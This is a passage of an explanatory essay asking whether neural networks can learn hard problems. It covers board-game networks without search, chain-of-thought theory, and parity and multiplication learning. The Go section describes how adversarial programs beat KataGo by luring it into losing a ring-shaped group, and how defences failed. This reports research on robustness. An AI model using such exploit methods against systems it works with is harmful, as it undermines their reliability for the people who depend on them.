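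### The argument from evolution

Evolution is a physical process, and it produced creatures with human-level language. Guerzhoy argues that if producing such creatures is intractable for any physical process, then either something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth or P = NP, meaning that problems like finding the shortest block plan have fast solutions. He finds P = NP easier to believe, although most computer scientists reject it. He therefore thinks that sceptics who assume P ≠ NP may be assuming part of what they need to prove.

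However, Guerzhoy's own point about SAT suggests a third possibility, that producing human-level intelligence is one of the easy cases of a problem that is hard in general. Evolution's success would then not be evidence about whether P = NP. Such easy cases seem to be common. According to *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits that P = NP would bring, while encryption remains unbroken.

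The argument is stronger as evidence about intelligence alone. Cotra estimates that animal brains performed about 10⁴¹ operations, or roughly 2¹³⁶, over evolutionary history. The human genome has about 6 billion bits, so there are about 2 to the power 6 billion possible genomes of that length. Blind search could have tried only a negligible fraction of them. Either a great many genomes lead to intelligence, or partial successes guided evolution towards it. In both cases, the problem is much easier than the worst case.

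This reasoning could still fail in several ways. Guerzhoy himself mentions that even if intelligence almost never evolves, any creatures able to ask about it will live on a planet where it did, so its appearance on Earth doesn't show that it was likely. Evolution also had no set target and could have produced any intelligent creature, whereas Dr. Ingenia has to match the behaviour of an existing species. And a search that took a whole planet hundreds of millions of years might be too large for engineers to repeat, even if it wasn't exponential. Evolution is therefore evidence against intractability in principle, but it doesn't rule out van Rooij and colleagues' forecast for the next few decades.

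### What is known to be hard to learn

The difficulty in Hirahara's theorem comes from the limit on program size. In his hard cases, when a perfect short program exists, it computes the parity of some hidden subset of the bits. School algebra quickly finds a parity rule that fits the examples. That rule takes about n bits to write down, one for each position, and the hard part is telling whether a much shorter program would also work. Dr. Ingenia could therefore learn all these cases with a little more memory. For situations 1,000 bits long, about 1,000 bits plus a short program would be enough.

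Hirahara's cases also don't need an astronomical number of examples. The counting formula for sets of programs works for any source of data, so about 555,000 examples are still enough to pick out an 8,000-bit program that is 99% accurate. The difficulty is finding the program in a reasonable time. The theorem by van Rooij and colleagues doesn't establish that the number of samples would become astronomical, although they list it among the resources that would. The theorem therefore gives little support to the old objection about running out of examples.

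Nobody has proved that learning is NP-hard when the learner may use a program of any practical size. Hirahara explains that one common type of proof can't establish this unless another widely held belief about complexity is false. There is still good reason to think that some easily computed functions can't be learned efficiently, because a fast learner that could predict the output of every efficient program from examples could break ciphers that are widely assumed to be secure. But nobody has shown that human-level intelligence requires learning one of these functions.

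## Can a network learn to play well without searching?

A network that doesn't search can play chess well enough to beat very strong people at fast online games. But it still loses to programs that search, and it learned from a search program's answers. Board games test the objection more directly than theorems about learning do. Every position has a best result under perfect play, so the normative function exists. In some games, researchers can also change the size of the board and measure how much training the network needs at each size.

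### Hex on larger boards

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides with a chain of stones wins. The rules are the same at every board size. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9.

He used AlphaZero, a DeepMind method in which a program learns entirely by playing against itself. The network starts out random. Given a position, it suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search then follows the promising moves further ahead and usually finds a better move than the network's own choice. Training adjusts the network towards the search's choices, and the improved network guides the next search.

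Jones measured strength on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%. He set perfect play at zero, using MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Training with ten times as much computation raised the rating by about 500 points. Adding a row and a column to the board lowered it by about 430 points, and making up that loss took about seven times the computation. Going from 3×3 to 9×9 takes six such steps, so the computation needed for perfect play rose by a factor of 7⁶, or about 118,000.

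This growth is exponential in the board's side length, but far slower than the growth in the number of positions. Each cell is empty or holds a stone of one of two colours, so there are at most 3⁹ (about 20,000) arrangements on the smallest board and at most 3⁸¹ (about 4 × 10³⁸) on the largest.

The factor of seven also measures computation rather than examples. Jones stopped training after at most 400 million positions on the 3×3 board and 2 billion on the 9×9 board, only five times as many. His limit on computation rose 100,000-fold, mainly because the networks grew from at most four layers of two units to eight layers of 1,024. These limits don't show how few examples would have been enough, and 400 million is clearly far more than a board with 20,000 arrangements needs. But the best 9×9 networks were competitive with a perfect player after training on a negligible fraction of the possible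 positions. The experiment gives no evidence that examples would run out on boards of this size.

It doesn't show that the networks had learned a general rule for Hex either. Jones trained separate networks for each board size and didn't test them on larger boards. He had wondered whether performance would jump at some point, which might have meant that a network had found a key insight, but it changed smoothly throughout. The trend was regular enough that results on small boards predicted those on larger ones. "Perfect" here means playing evenly with MoHex over 128 games, which is easier than finding the best move in every position.

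All these players searched a tree of 64 positions for each move. On the 9×9 board, Jones also varied the amount of search. With ten times as much computation in training, a player could do as well with about a fifteenth of the computation during play, down to the point where the network chose its move without searching. At that rate, a network would need very roughly 34 times as much training to play as well without the 64-position search. Jones had expected that players would need much less computation to improve through search than through training. His explanation for the actual rate is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

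A network can therefore do without search if it trains for longer, at least on a 9×9 board. Jones reports how much extra training replaces a given amount of search for that board size only. If replacing search took steadily more training as boards grew, the objection would be a fair one about networks that answer in a single pass, even if AlphaZero as a whole, with its search, still played well.

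### Chess without search

The best-known attempt to remove search from play comes from Google DeepMind. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and ran Stockfish, the leading chess program, on the positions in them. Stockfish spent a twentieth of a second on each legal move to estimate the chance of winning after it, which produced 15.3 billion move values.

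The team then trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict these values. A network scores each legal move, about 30 in a typical position, and plays the one with the highest score. Each score takes a single pass through the network, and no part of the program works through the opponent's possible replies.

The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in blitz (fast games) against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" because online ratings run well above those from over-the-board tournaments and nobody has tested these networks at slow time limits. The ban on search also had a small exception. The network sometimes failed to settle on one of several ways of winning, so when it gave each of its top five moves a more than 99% chance of winning,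 the program played Stockfish's choice.

Against other programs the network did much worse. These are the ratings from the team's own tournament, which aren't comparable with Lichess ratings against people:

| Player | Search during play | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Network, 136 million parameters | No | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Network, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
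| AlphaZero, move-choosing network alone | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, move-choosing network alone | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for the training data | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The largest network rated 412 Elo points below Stockfish, the program it learned from, so it should score only about 9% against it. Chess masters who studied the network's games found that most of its losses to programs could each be explained by a single tactical blunder. The network rated much higher against people, perhaps partly because they punish such blunders less reliably and often resign lost positions that a program would play on.

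Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether more scale would close the gap or new ideas are needed. Going from 9 to 136 million parameters gained 234 rating points, but the next doubling gained only 40. *CHSM8* (2026), which introduces another chess network, rated the same three networks against Stockfish and found the middle one strongest, at 2584 compared with 2505 for the largest. So the last doubling may not have helped.

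More data helped networks of every size. With only 10,000 games, networks of 7 million parameters or more began to memorise their training data and did worse on new positions. With 100,000 or a million games, this problem disappeared, and larger networks generally solved more puzzles. Adding layers helped only up to a point. Among networks with the same number of parameters, those with 16 layers solved 81.3% of puzzles, while those with 8 or 32 solved 79.5%.

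What a network has to predict also affects whether size helps. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) compared an ordinary network that predicts only the next move with one that also predicts how the game will continue. With 100,000 games, the ordinary network's accuracy peaked at 37% with four layers and fell slightly as it got deeper. The second network reached 52% with 16 layers and was still improving. With only 10,000 games it reached 43%, which is better than the ordinary network did with 100,000. It refines its forecast repeatedly, so it isn't a pure single-pass player, but the comparison shows that the number of examples needed depends heavily on what the examples contain.

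### Better designs and small networks that search

With a better design, a smaller network can also play as well as a larger one. The DeepMind network receives the board as a line of symbols, in which opposite corners are far apart even though a bishop can travel between them in one move. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a network called Chessformer that can learn which squares are related by the way pieces move. Chessformer slightly exceeded the 270-million-parameter network's rating with a thirtieth of the computation.

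A later version, described in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), learns to adjust those relations to the position on the board. With 191 million parameters and a single pass per move, it reached a rating of 2374, compared with 2299 for the DeepMind network, and used about one fifty-sixth of the computation. When it instead scored the position after every legal move, it reached 2466. People improved the network's inductive bias by thinking about chess, so this progress isn't due to scale alone.

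Search still adds more than any of these changes. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) trained a network of only 6.3 million parameters by self-play. On the paper's own rating scale, the network scored 1658 without search and 3251 with 100,000 search steps per move.

### Where the answers came from

Darwiche left open whether a good enough playing function could be stored and learned from the available data. This now seems possible for strong human play at chess. A network with 270 million parameters learned such a function from about 15 billion move values, or about 57 per parameter. Those values cover almost none of the possible positions. Memorisation can't explain the result, because only 1.3% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training.

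This is good evidence against the idea that a learner must see most of a problem's cases. It doesn't show how the data requirement grows with the size of the problem, because the board always had 64 squares. The data was also available only because Stockfish, a program that could already play chess, had produced it, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor, or about 24 years. The network's achievement was learning to approximate the results of Stockfish's search without repeating it, but nobody could build such a training set for a problem that no program can yet solve well.

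Chessformer also learned from search, because its training games came from an earlier Leela network that searched 600 positions for each move. In early experiments, Monroe and colleagues found that games from different kinds of network were about equally useful for training. They concluded that the strength of the searching player matters far more than which network guides the search.

Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve a Chessformer network through self-play without search. Their best-rated version gained about 17 points, give or take 8, and they warn that picking the best of many runs exaggerates the gain. The training was short and began from a network that had learned from search, so the result is weak evidence about how well a network could play if it trained without search from the start.

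In one of their comparisons, a version trained directly on puzzles solved 96.8% of them, up from 93.9%, but its playing strength fell by 258 points. This matters for the DeepMind results because Ruoss and colleagues measured the effect of more data mainly by puzzle accuracy. They found that puzzle accuracy tracked playing strength well among their own networks, but evidently the two don't always rise together.

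### Looking ahead inside the network

A network that plays well in one pass might rely on a huge collection of rules of thumb, or it might have learned to look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined one of Leela's networks, with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In each puzzle, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player then makes what they call the third move.

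Leela's network keeps a separate set of internal values for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered board, then copied the values for one square from the second run into the first. If the probability the network gave the right move then fell sharply, that square must have held information the choice depended on. The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Replacing its values in one of the later layers had an average effect equivalent to cutting the right move's probability from 50% to 13%. For the most important of the other squares, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, the equivalent drop was to about 37%.

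They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. They then trained a simple program to read the third move out of the network's internal values, and it was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random parameters.

These results make it hard to argue that such a network only matches surface patterns. But looking ahead was especially likely to matter in these puzzles, and Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play, so they don't claim that the network compares many lines as a search program does. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the network considers alternative lines. He traced its look-ahead as far as the seventh move, counting both players' turns, but the signal weakened with distance and the look-ahead seemed to be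 near its limit there.

The network can find the right move by looking ahead and still play another. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) identified 8,648 puzzles in which the middle layers favoured the winning move and later layers replaced it, usually with a quieter one. The look-ahead worked normally in these positions, and shifting the network's internal values away from safe play restored the right answer in 71.7% of them. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a position in which a newer Leela network gave an immediate checkmate a probability of 28.8% and another move 35.8%. Some single-pass errors therefore occur after the network has worked out the answer, and better training might remove them.

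Other errors increase with the depth of the problem. Miłosz and colleagues tested a Chessformer network on positions with a forced checkmate. It solved 99.9% of mates in one move, 98.8% in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. Longer mates require more correct moves in a row, but that probably doesn't explain the whole decline. If the rest of a five-move mate is as hard as a typical four-move mate, the network finds the first move only about 75% of the time, compared with 99% for a two-move mate. We would expect this from a calculation with a fixed number of steps, although deep mates may also be rarer in the training data.

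### Unfamiliar boards

A network that had learned chess as a set of general rules should also cope with positions unlike those in its training data. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter network to copy Stockfish's best moves. They first removed from the training data every position with extra pieces, such as a third queen, or in which one side had two bishops on squares of the same colour.

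The network still made legal moves on about 97% of the excluded boards. On invented boards with as many as 15 knights, 90% of its moves were legal. The rules for moving pieces are short, and the network seems to have learned them in a fairly general form. Choosing good moves was harder. The network's move matched Stockfish's first choice in 56% of ordinary positions, about 30% of the excluded kinds, and 2% of the invented boards.

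Agreement with Stockfish can understate how well the network plays, because a player with three queens may have many winning moves. On puzzles with only one good move, the network played it 67.7% of the time on unfamiliar boards and 70.5% on ordinary ones. So its tactical skill carried over well to moderately unusual positions and failed only on boards that no real game would produce.

The results are less encouraging for Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start. The smallest DeepMind network was rated 2054 at ordinary chess on Lichess, mostly against programs, but only 1539 at Fischer random. Ruoss and colleagues didn't report testing the largest network on it. People can't rely on memorised openings in Fischer random either, but the rules and the aim are the same as in ordinary chess.

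This may be partly because networks learn common positions best. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) studied AlphaZero networks on four smaller games. In Connect Four, the networks judged frequent positions more accurately than rare ones, even though the rare ones were generally easier for a conventional program to solve. In checkers and Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. These games have unusually many repeated positions near the end. The largest networks got better at those positions but worse at the early ones, which matter more. However, every player also used search.

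### A ring of stones

Go programs still have a weakness that getting better at ordinary play hasn't removed. In Go, a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any person. The program gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it, and KataGo doesn't detect the danger in time to save the group.

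The trick worked even when KataGo examined up to 10 million positions per move. Search doesn't fix the problem because KataGo uses the same network to judge the positions its search reaches, so the network's mistake carries over into the search. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on examples of the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences: training on hand-constructed positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and replacing the network with one of a different design. Some stopped the earlier attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained against it. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variants of the ring.

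This looks like learning case by case. Rings of this kind seldom arise between strong players, so self-play provides few examples. Adding more examples protects the network against those versions but doesn't teach it to handle the next one. A person who understands capture can count the empty points around a ring as they would around any other group. However, the attackers kept finding variations on one theme rather than unrelated weaknesses, so the gap in what the networks had learned may be fairly narrow. The redesigned network also failed, so a quirk of KataGo's original design is unlikely to be the only cause.

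## What changes when a network writes out its steps?

A network that answers in a single pass can take only as many successive steps as it has layers, but one that writes out a chain of thought can take as many as the problem requires. It may also have less to learn, because the rule for taking the next step is often far simpler than the function that maps the whole problem to its answer.

### Circuits and programs

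Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, has long argued that neural networks are circuits and that circuits are a poor way to express general rules. In a circuit, signals pass once through a fixed arrangement of components, whereas a program can repeat an instruction as often as needed and apply it to any object.

According to Russell's *Unifying Logic and Probability*, the rules of chess fill about one page in first-order logic, which can state a rule for every piece and every square at once. They fill 100,000 pages in propositional logic, which needs a separate statement for each piece, square and move number. They would fill 10³⁸ pages as a finite automaton, which lists the possible states of the game one by one. Russell adds that concise models are easier to learn. This fits the formula for counting candidate functions, in which the number of examples sufficient to learn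 a rule grows in proportion to the rule's length.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) lists the "expressive limitations of circuit-based representations" among six reasons to expect AI to move away from training single large networks. He was still making the argument in February 2026, according to a podcast summary, Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026).

Circuits are less limited than this suggests when the input length is fixed. *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025) explains that if a program can solve a problem in polynomial time, circuits of polynomial size can solve it too, with a different circuit for each input length. The program has the advantage of covering every length. A learner that had to build each circuit separately might need new examples for each one.

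Language models apply the same parameters at every position in a text, so they can store an instruction such as "do this to every digit" once instead of relearning it for each input length. But in a single pass, a model can't carry out more successive operations for a longer input than for a shorter one.

### What a single pass can compute

Nearly all language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token and update all the lists at once in every layer. In each layer, an operation called attention first gives each token a weighted average of information from other tokens, with more weight on those that seem relevant. A small network then processes each token's list separately. A longer input adds more lists to update in parallel, but the number of layers stays the same.

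*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what such a network can compute when the number of layers stays fixed and the input length n grows. Many of the results assume that the network stores each number with about log n bits of precision, just enough to count positions in the input.

Under that assumption, a circuit of fixed depth can imitate the whole network using AND, OR and NOT gates, plus majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. Researchers prove this by replacing each part of each layer with a small circuit and joining the circuits together. The majority gates are necessary because averaging many numbers involves counting. TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

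TC⁰ probably leaves out many problems that a simple program can solve. One is tracking a ball under one of five cups through many swaps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) also mentions working out what follows from a set of if-then rules, and deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. Nobody has proved that these problems are outside TC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC⁰ might even contain every problem with a polynomial-time solution, although few theorists expect this.

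The limit is also less severe in practice than it sounds. A network could follow the cups by combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. Each round halves the number of swaps left to combine, so a million swaps would take only 20 rounds. If a network of ordinary depth learned this method in training, and each round took a few layers, it could follow all the swaps in a single pass.

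Parity and multiplication are both in TC⁰. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, transformers of fixed depth can solve every problem in that class if the lists of numbers are allowed to get longer as n grows. So the fixed number of layers need not be the reason a network fails to learn parity or multiplication.

### What written steps add

With a chain of thought, the same network can work like a computer's processor, using the text as its memory. Merrill and Sabharwal prove this by constructing a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one square at a time.

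Each token the network writes records one step of the machine, including the symbol it put on the tape and the direction it moved. The network can't go back and change earlier tokens, so it has to reconstruct what the tape now holds. It adds up the moves so far to find the machine's current square, then looks up the symbol the machine wrote when it was last on that square. Attention can do both the adding and the looking up.

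How much this helps depends on how many steps the network may write.

| Steps for an input of length n | If n = 1,000 | What the network can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | About 10 | Little or nothing more |
| About n | 1,000 | Simulate any finite-state machine, such as one that follows the cups |
| About n² | 1 million | Decide whether a route exists in a one-way network |
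| Any fixed power of n | Varies | Solve exactly the problems that have polynomial-time solutions |

The positive results in the table assume idealised attention, which averages equally over the best-matching tokens and ignores the rest. They also require small changes to the standard design and a precision that grows slowly with the length of the text. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a fixed precision can be enough. T written steps can then reproduce any circuit with T gates, but the network's lists of numbers have to get slightly longer as n grows. In 2023, Guhao Feng and colleagues found a kind of arithmetic that transformers can do with written steps but probably can't do without them.

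One long chain of steps can sometimes do what several short chains cannot. *Let Me Think!* (2025) describes problems about connections in a graph for which it can take exponentially many short chains to match a single long one.

These theorems answer much of Russell's complaint about what networks can express. A fixed network that can write and reread its own notes can run any program that finishes in polynomial time. But the theorems only prove that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that running a large network for a polynomial number of steps is likely impractical. Even that many steps are probably too few for problems such as finding the shortest block plan.

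### Why steps can save examples

Written steps also affect how many examples a network needs, and parity is the clearest example. Suppose the answer is the parity of the first, second and fourth of five bits, and the input is 01010. An example without steps contains only the input and the answer, 0. An example with steps also contains the running parity after each relevant bit, which is 0, then 1, then 0. Each step depends only on the previous parity and one more bit, so the network has four cases to learn. The parity changes if the new bit is 1 and otherwise stays the same.

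The running totals also show which bits matter, because the total changes exactly when the next relevant bit is 1. With 100 bits and 20 random examples, the chance that any irrelevant bit fits this pattern at a given step is about one in 10,000, so a patient person could find the rule by comparing columns of 0s and 1s.

Writing out the steps helps gradient training for a similar reason. No single bit is correlated with the final answer, but given the previous total, exactly one bit is correlated with the next total, so the averages used in training now contain useful information.

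Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, analyse a simplified one-layer transformer. They prove that it can represent parity without writing out steps. But learning to do reliably better than chance without steps needs a number of examples exponential in k, the number of relevant bits, if training has limited memory and makes only a fixed number of passes through the data. With steps, a number roughly proportional to n, the length of the string, is enough. The theorems apply only when k is somewhat smaller than n, and the result with steps depends on a particular way of setting the starting parameters.

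They also trained an ordinary four-layer transformer on strings of 30 bits and recorded how many examples it had seen when it first got every test case right. This number rose exponentially with k when the network didn't write out its steps, but only linearly when it did. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved a related result in 2024, in which a transformer given the intermediate parities learns the function in a single update of its parameters.

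An example with steps contains more information than one without, so the comparison isn't entirely even. But a little over n examples without steps are already enough to identify the rule, so the learner's difficulty isn't a lack of information.

Nirmit Joshi and colleagues generalized this point in 2025. They consider a learner that produces every step with the same rule, as in column addition. Each candidate rule gives only one function from problems to final answers, however many times the learner applies it, so there are no more functions than rules. The counting formula therefore gives the same number of examples for long chains as for short ones, even if the examples show no steps.

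For rules like this, seeing the steps helps mainly by making the search easier. The learner can check a candidate rule against one step at a time. If it sees only final answers, it has to run each candidate to the end, and it learns little from those that are nearly right. As before, the formula gives no guarantee for problems longer than those in the training set.

### Learning to multiply

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues used a more familiar test, multiplication. GPT-4 gave the right product for 59% of pairs of three-digit numbers but only 4% of pairs of four-digit numbers. They also further trained an older model, GPT-3, on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones, and training on worked solutions didn't fix this. The researchers concluded that the models were matching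 pieces of calculations from their training data without learning the general procedure.

Yuntian Deng and colleagues (2024) got much further with a far smaller model by changing how it trained. They first trained GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with a little over 100 million parameters, on multiplication problems with every step written out. They then deleted the steps a few at a time and kept training until the model had to give the answer alone. By the end it could multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy, using one pass for each digit of the answer. When trained only on problems and answers, the same model couldn't multiply numbers of more than four digits, so it needed the written steps only while learning.

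Xiaoyan Bai and colleagues looked for the reason in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025). Some digits of a product are much easier to learn than others. The last digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers being multiplied. When both numbers have four digits, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten products of digit pairs, four in its own column and six that affect the carry. A network trained in the ordinary way learned the easy digits at the two ends but not the middle ones, so almost none of its complete answers were right.

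A network trained with Deng's method learned to store products of digit pairs and retrieve them when needed. Bai and colleagues then trained an ordinary network to also predict the running sum for each column. It got 99% of its answers right without seeing any written steps. This network had only two layers, so lack of depth can't have been the obstacle. As with parity, the network could represent the function but didn't learn it from final answers alone.

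### Shortcuts in logic puzzles

In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), Honghua Zhang and colleagues tested whether BERT, an early transformer, could tell if a statement followed from a list of facts and if-then rules. They proved that BERT could represent a method that solves every problem in their set, so any failure had to come from training.

The puzzles were generated in two ways that could produce the same puzzles but with different frequencies. After training on one kind, BERT was almost perfect on new puzzles of that kind but did much worse on the other. This is partly because a statement is more likely to follow when there are more rules, so the number of rules is a clue to the answer, and its reliability depends on how the puzzles are generated. Using that clue would still have helped BERT on extra training examples from the same source.

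Writing out each deduction makes that shortcut less useful, because the number of rules does little to help the network choose the next step. But writing out steps doesn't rule out all shortcuts, as GPT-3's failure on larger multiplications shows.

### From short problems to long ones

Experiments on addition give the clearest evidence that a network can learn from short problems and then solve longer ones. In 2024 Sean McLeish and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers of up to 20 digits, and the networks reached up to 99% accuracy on sums of 100-digit numbers. Their main change was to mark each digit with its position in the number, which helps the network line up the columns.

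Yongchao Zhou and colleagues, also in 2024, trained networks to add numbers of up to 40 digits and got them to add 100-digit numbers. But the results depended heavily on the random starting parameters and the order of the training examples, so two networks trained in almost the same way could perform very differently on long sums.

A 2025 method from Nayoung Lee and colleagues lets a network learn to solve longer problems without being given longer examples. The network answers problems slightly longer than those it has practised, a filter removes likely mistakes where necessary, and the network trains on the rest. By repeating this, it went from adding 10-digit numbers to adding 100-digit ones.

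There are about 10²⁰⁰ pairs of 100-digit numbers, so these networks can't have seen most of them in training. The number of examples needed doesn't have to multiply with each extra digit, so premise 3 of the objection is false for addition. However, the researchers knew the column method and chose ways of writing numbers that suit it, such as putting the last digit first. They couldn't have given the same help with a problem whose rule nobody knows.

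### Where the steps come from

In the experiments on parity and multiplication, the researchers could generate the steps with a program because they already knew the procedure. A language model first learns to write steps from textbooks, worked exercises and online explanations written by people. But people leave out steps that seem obvious to them, and they seldom publish their failed attempts.

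Training by reward is another source of worked solutions. A model writes many attempts at a problem, a verifier checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write the solutions, but the model must already succeed some of the time. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, only about one attempt in a million succeeds. At 90% per step, about one in eight does. A model that has already learned from human writing therefore has a large head start.

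Rewarding only the final answer wouldn't make parity easy to learn from scratch, because a chain of steps that misses even one relevant bit does no better than guessing. But in long multiplication, a correct product is good evidence that the steps were sound, because a lucky guess is very unlikely.

In an interview with Handelsblatt (2026), Russell describes reasoning models as language models combined with classical algorithms that systematically work through many possible steps. This description fits some systems better than others, because a model can also learn from rewards to write one long chain of steps without a separate search program.

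Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, has a different doubt. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes companies that build practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. People don't need special training for every piece of software. Patel argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they won't, AGI isn't close.

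His argument leaves open an intermediate possibility, that practice on many skills gradually makes a model better at picking up new ones. But it does imply that someone still has to build the practice environment for the next skill, because a verifier for arithmetic supplies unlimited practice only at arithmetic. Experiments on longer sums don't measure that work.

### Does training by reward scale?

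Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argued in October 2025 that training by reward scales badly and helps mainly by making longer chains of thought useful. He first cites OpenAI's charts of how o1, its first reasoning model, performed on questions from a mathematics competition. Its accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 80% when it used 100 times as much computation to answer, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much training by reward.

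Ord calculates from these slopes that training by reward must increase 10,000-fold to match the benefit of a 100-fold increase in computation at the time of answering. Results for OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, fit this estimate. Across both models, a 10,000-fold increase in training raised accuracy from about 26% to 88% on another version of the test.

One reason is that a model trained by reward learns little from each attempt. It may write thousands of words and find out only whether the final answer was right, whereas in next-word prediction it gets a correction at every word. Ord estimates that training by reward provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information as next-word prediction for the same amount of computation.

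The early gains from training by reward added little to the total cost because developers had started with so little of it. If this training costs 1% as much as the first stage, using ten times as much adds only 9% to the total. But a chart that xAI published for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the two stages had come to cost the same. Another tenfold increase would then multiply the total cost by 5.5, and each further one by nearly ten. Ord estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much training by reward.

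The exact figure is uncertain. It assumes that a 100-fold increase in ordinary training is worth about 1,000 times as much computation when answering. Ord cites Jones's Hex experiments in support, but Jones found a factor of 15 for every factor of ten in training, which gives only 225 for a 100-fold increase. At that rate the million falls to about 50,000, still far more than anyone could afford. The slopes also come mostly from one company's charts, which have no amounts of computation marked on the axis, and test scores flatten as they approach 100%.

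Progress since then has been faster than a pessimistic reader of Ord might have expected. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that models now complete software tasks that would take a professional a full day. This suggests that the cost of repeating the same training at a larger scale is a poor guide to how fast models will improve. The progress is still consistent with Ord's analysis, since he expected longer reasoning to keep producing gains and his estimates don't allow for better training methods.

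Ord regards longer chains as a way of giving a model more time, not more intelligence. But many larger problems, such as adding longer numbers or following more swaps, just require applying the same rule more times. If training by reward teaches a model to keep going accurately for 30 times as many steps, the model can solve larger problems without 30 times as many examples. Each time someone uses the model, though, producing a chain 30 times as long takes about 30 times as much computation.

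### Which premises survive

The objection's first premise, that a network learns a function from examples, still holds when the network writes out its steps, but the network has to learn a different function. The third premise, that the number of examples needed rises rapidly with problem size, then fails wherever one short rule generates every step and training can find that rule. Verifiers also weaken the fourth premise, because a developer who can check answers doesn't need a supply of worked solutions.

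Russell's own remarks suggest that writing out steps could matter well beyond arithmetic. In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), he says the universe doesn't contain enough data to learn a direct mapping from a lifetime of perceptions to the next action. But he adds that language makes long plans manageable. A 12-year-old who wants to understand the laws of physics can plan in units as large as "do a PhD". Language models learn the same vocabulary from text and can use it in their written steps, so they don't have to learn the direct mapping either.

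The objection still applies where no short rule exists, or where the rule takes exponentially many steps to carry out. It also applies to skills such as negotiation, where no program can reliably tell a good attempt from a bad one and the written record leaves out much of what skilled people do. Even when a short rule exists and the training examples show every step, a network may learn something that works only on problems of the sizes it saw in training, as GPT-3 did with multiplication.

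## How do language models cope with larger planning problems?

By 2026 the best language model tested on large planning problems solved slightly more of them than prize-winning conventional planning programs did. Three years earlier, language models couldn't reliably rearrange five blocks. Planning is a harder test than long addition because the solver has to work out which steps to take as well as carry them out.

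A planning problem has a start state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has conditions that must hold before the solver can use it, and effects that change the state. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a truck that must deliver a package from Paris to London. The action "drive" requires a connection between the truck's city and the next one, and its effect is to move the truck to that next city. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start state to the goal, in this case loading the package, driving and unloading.

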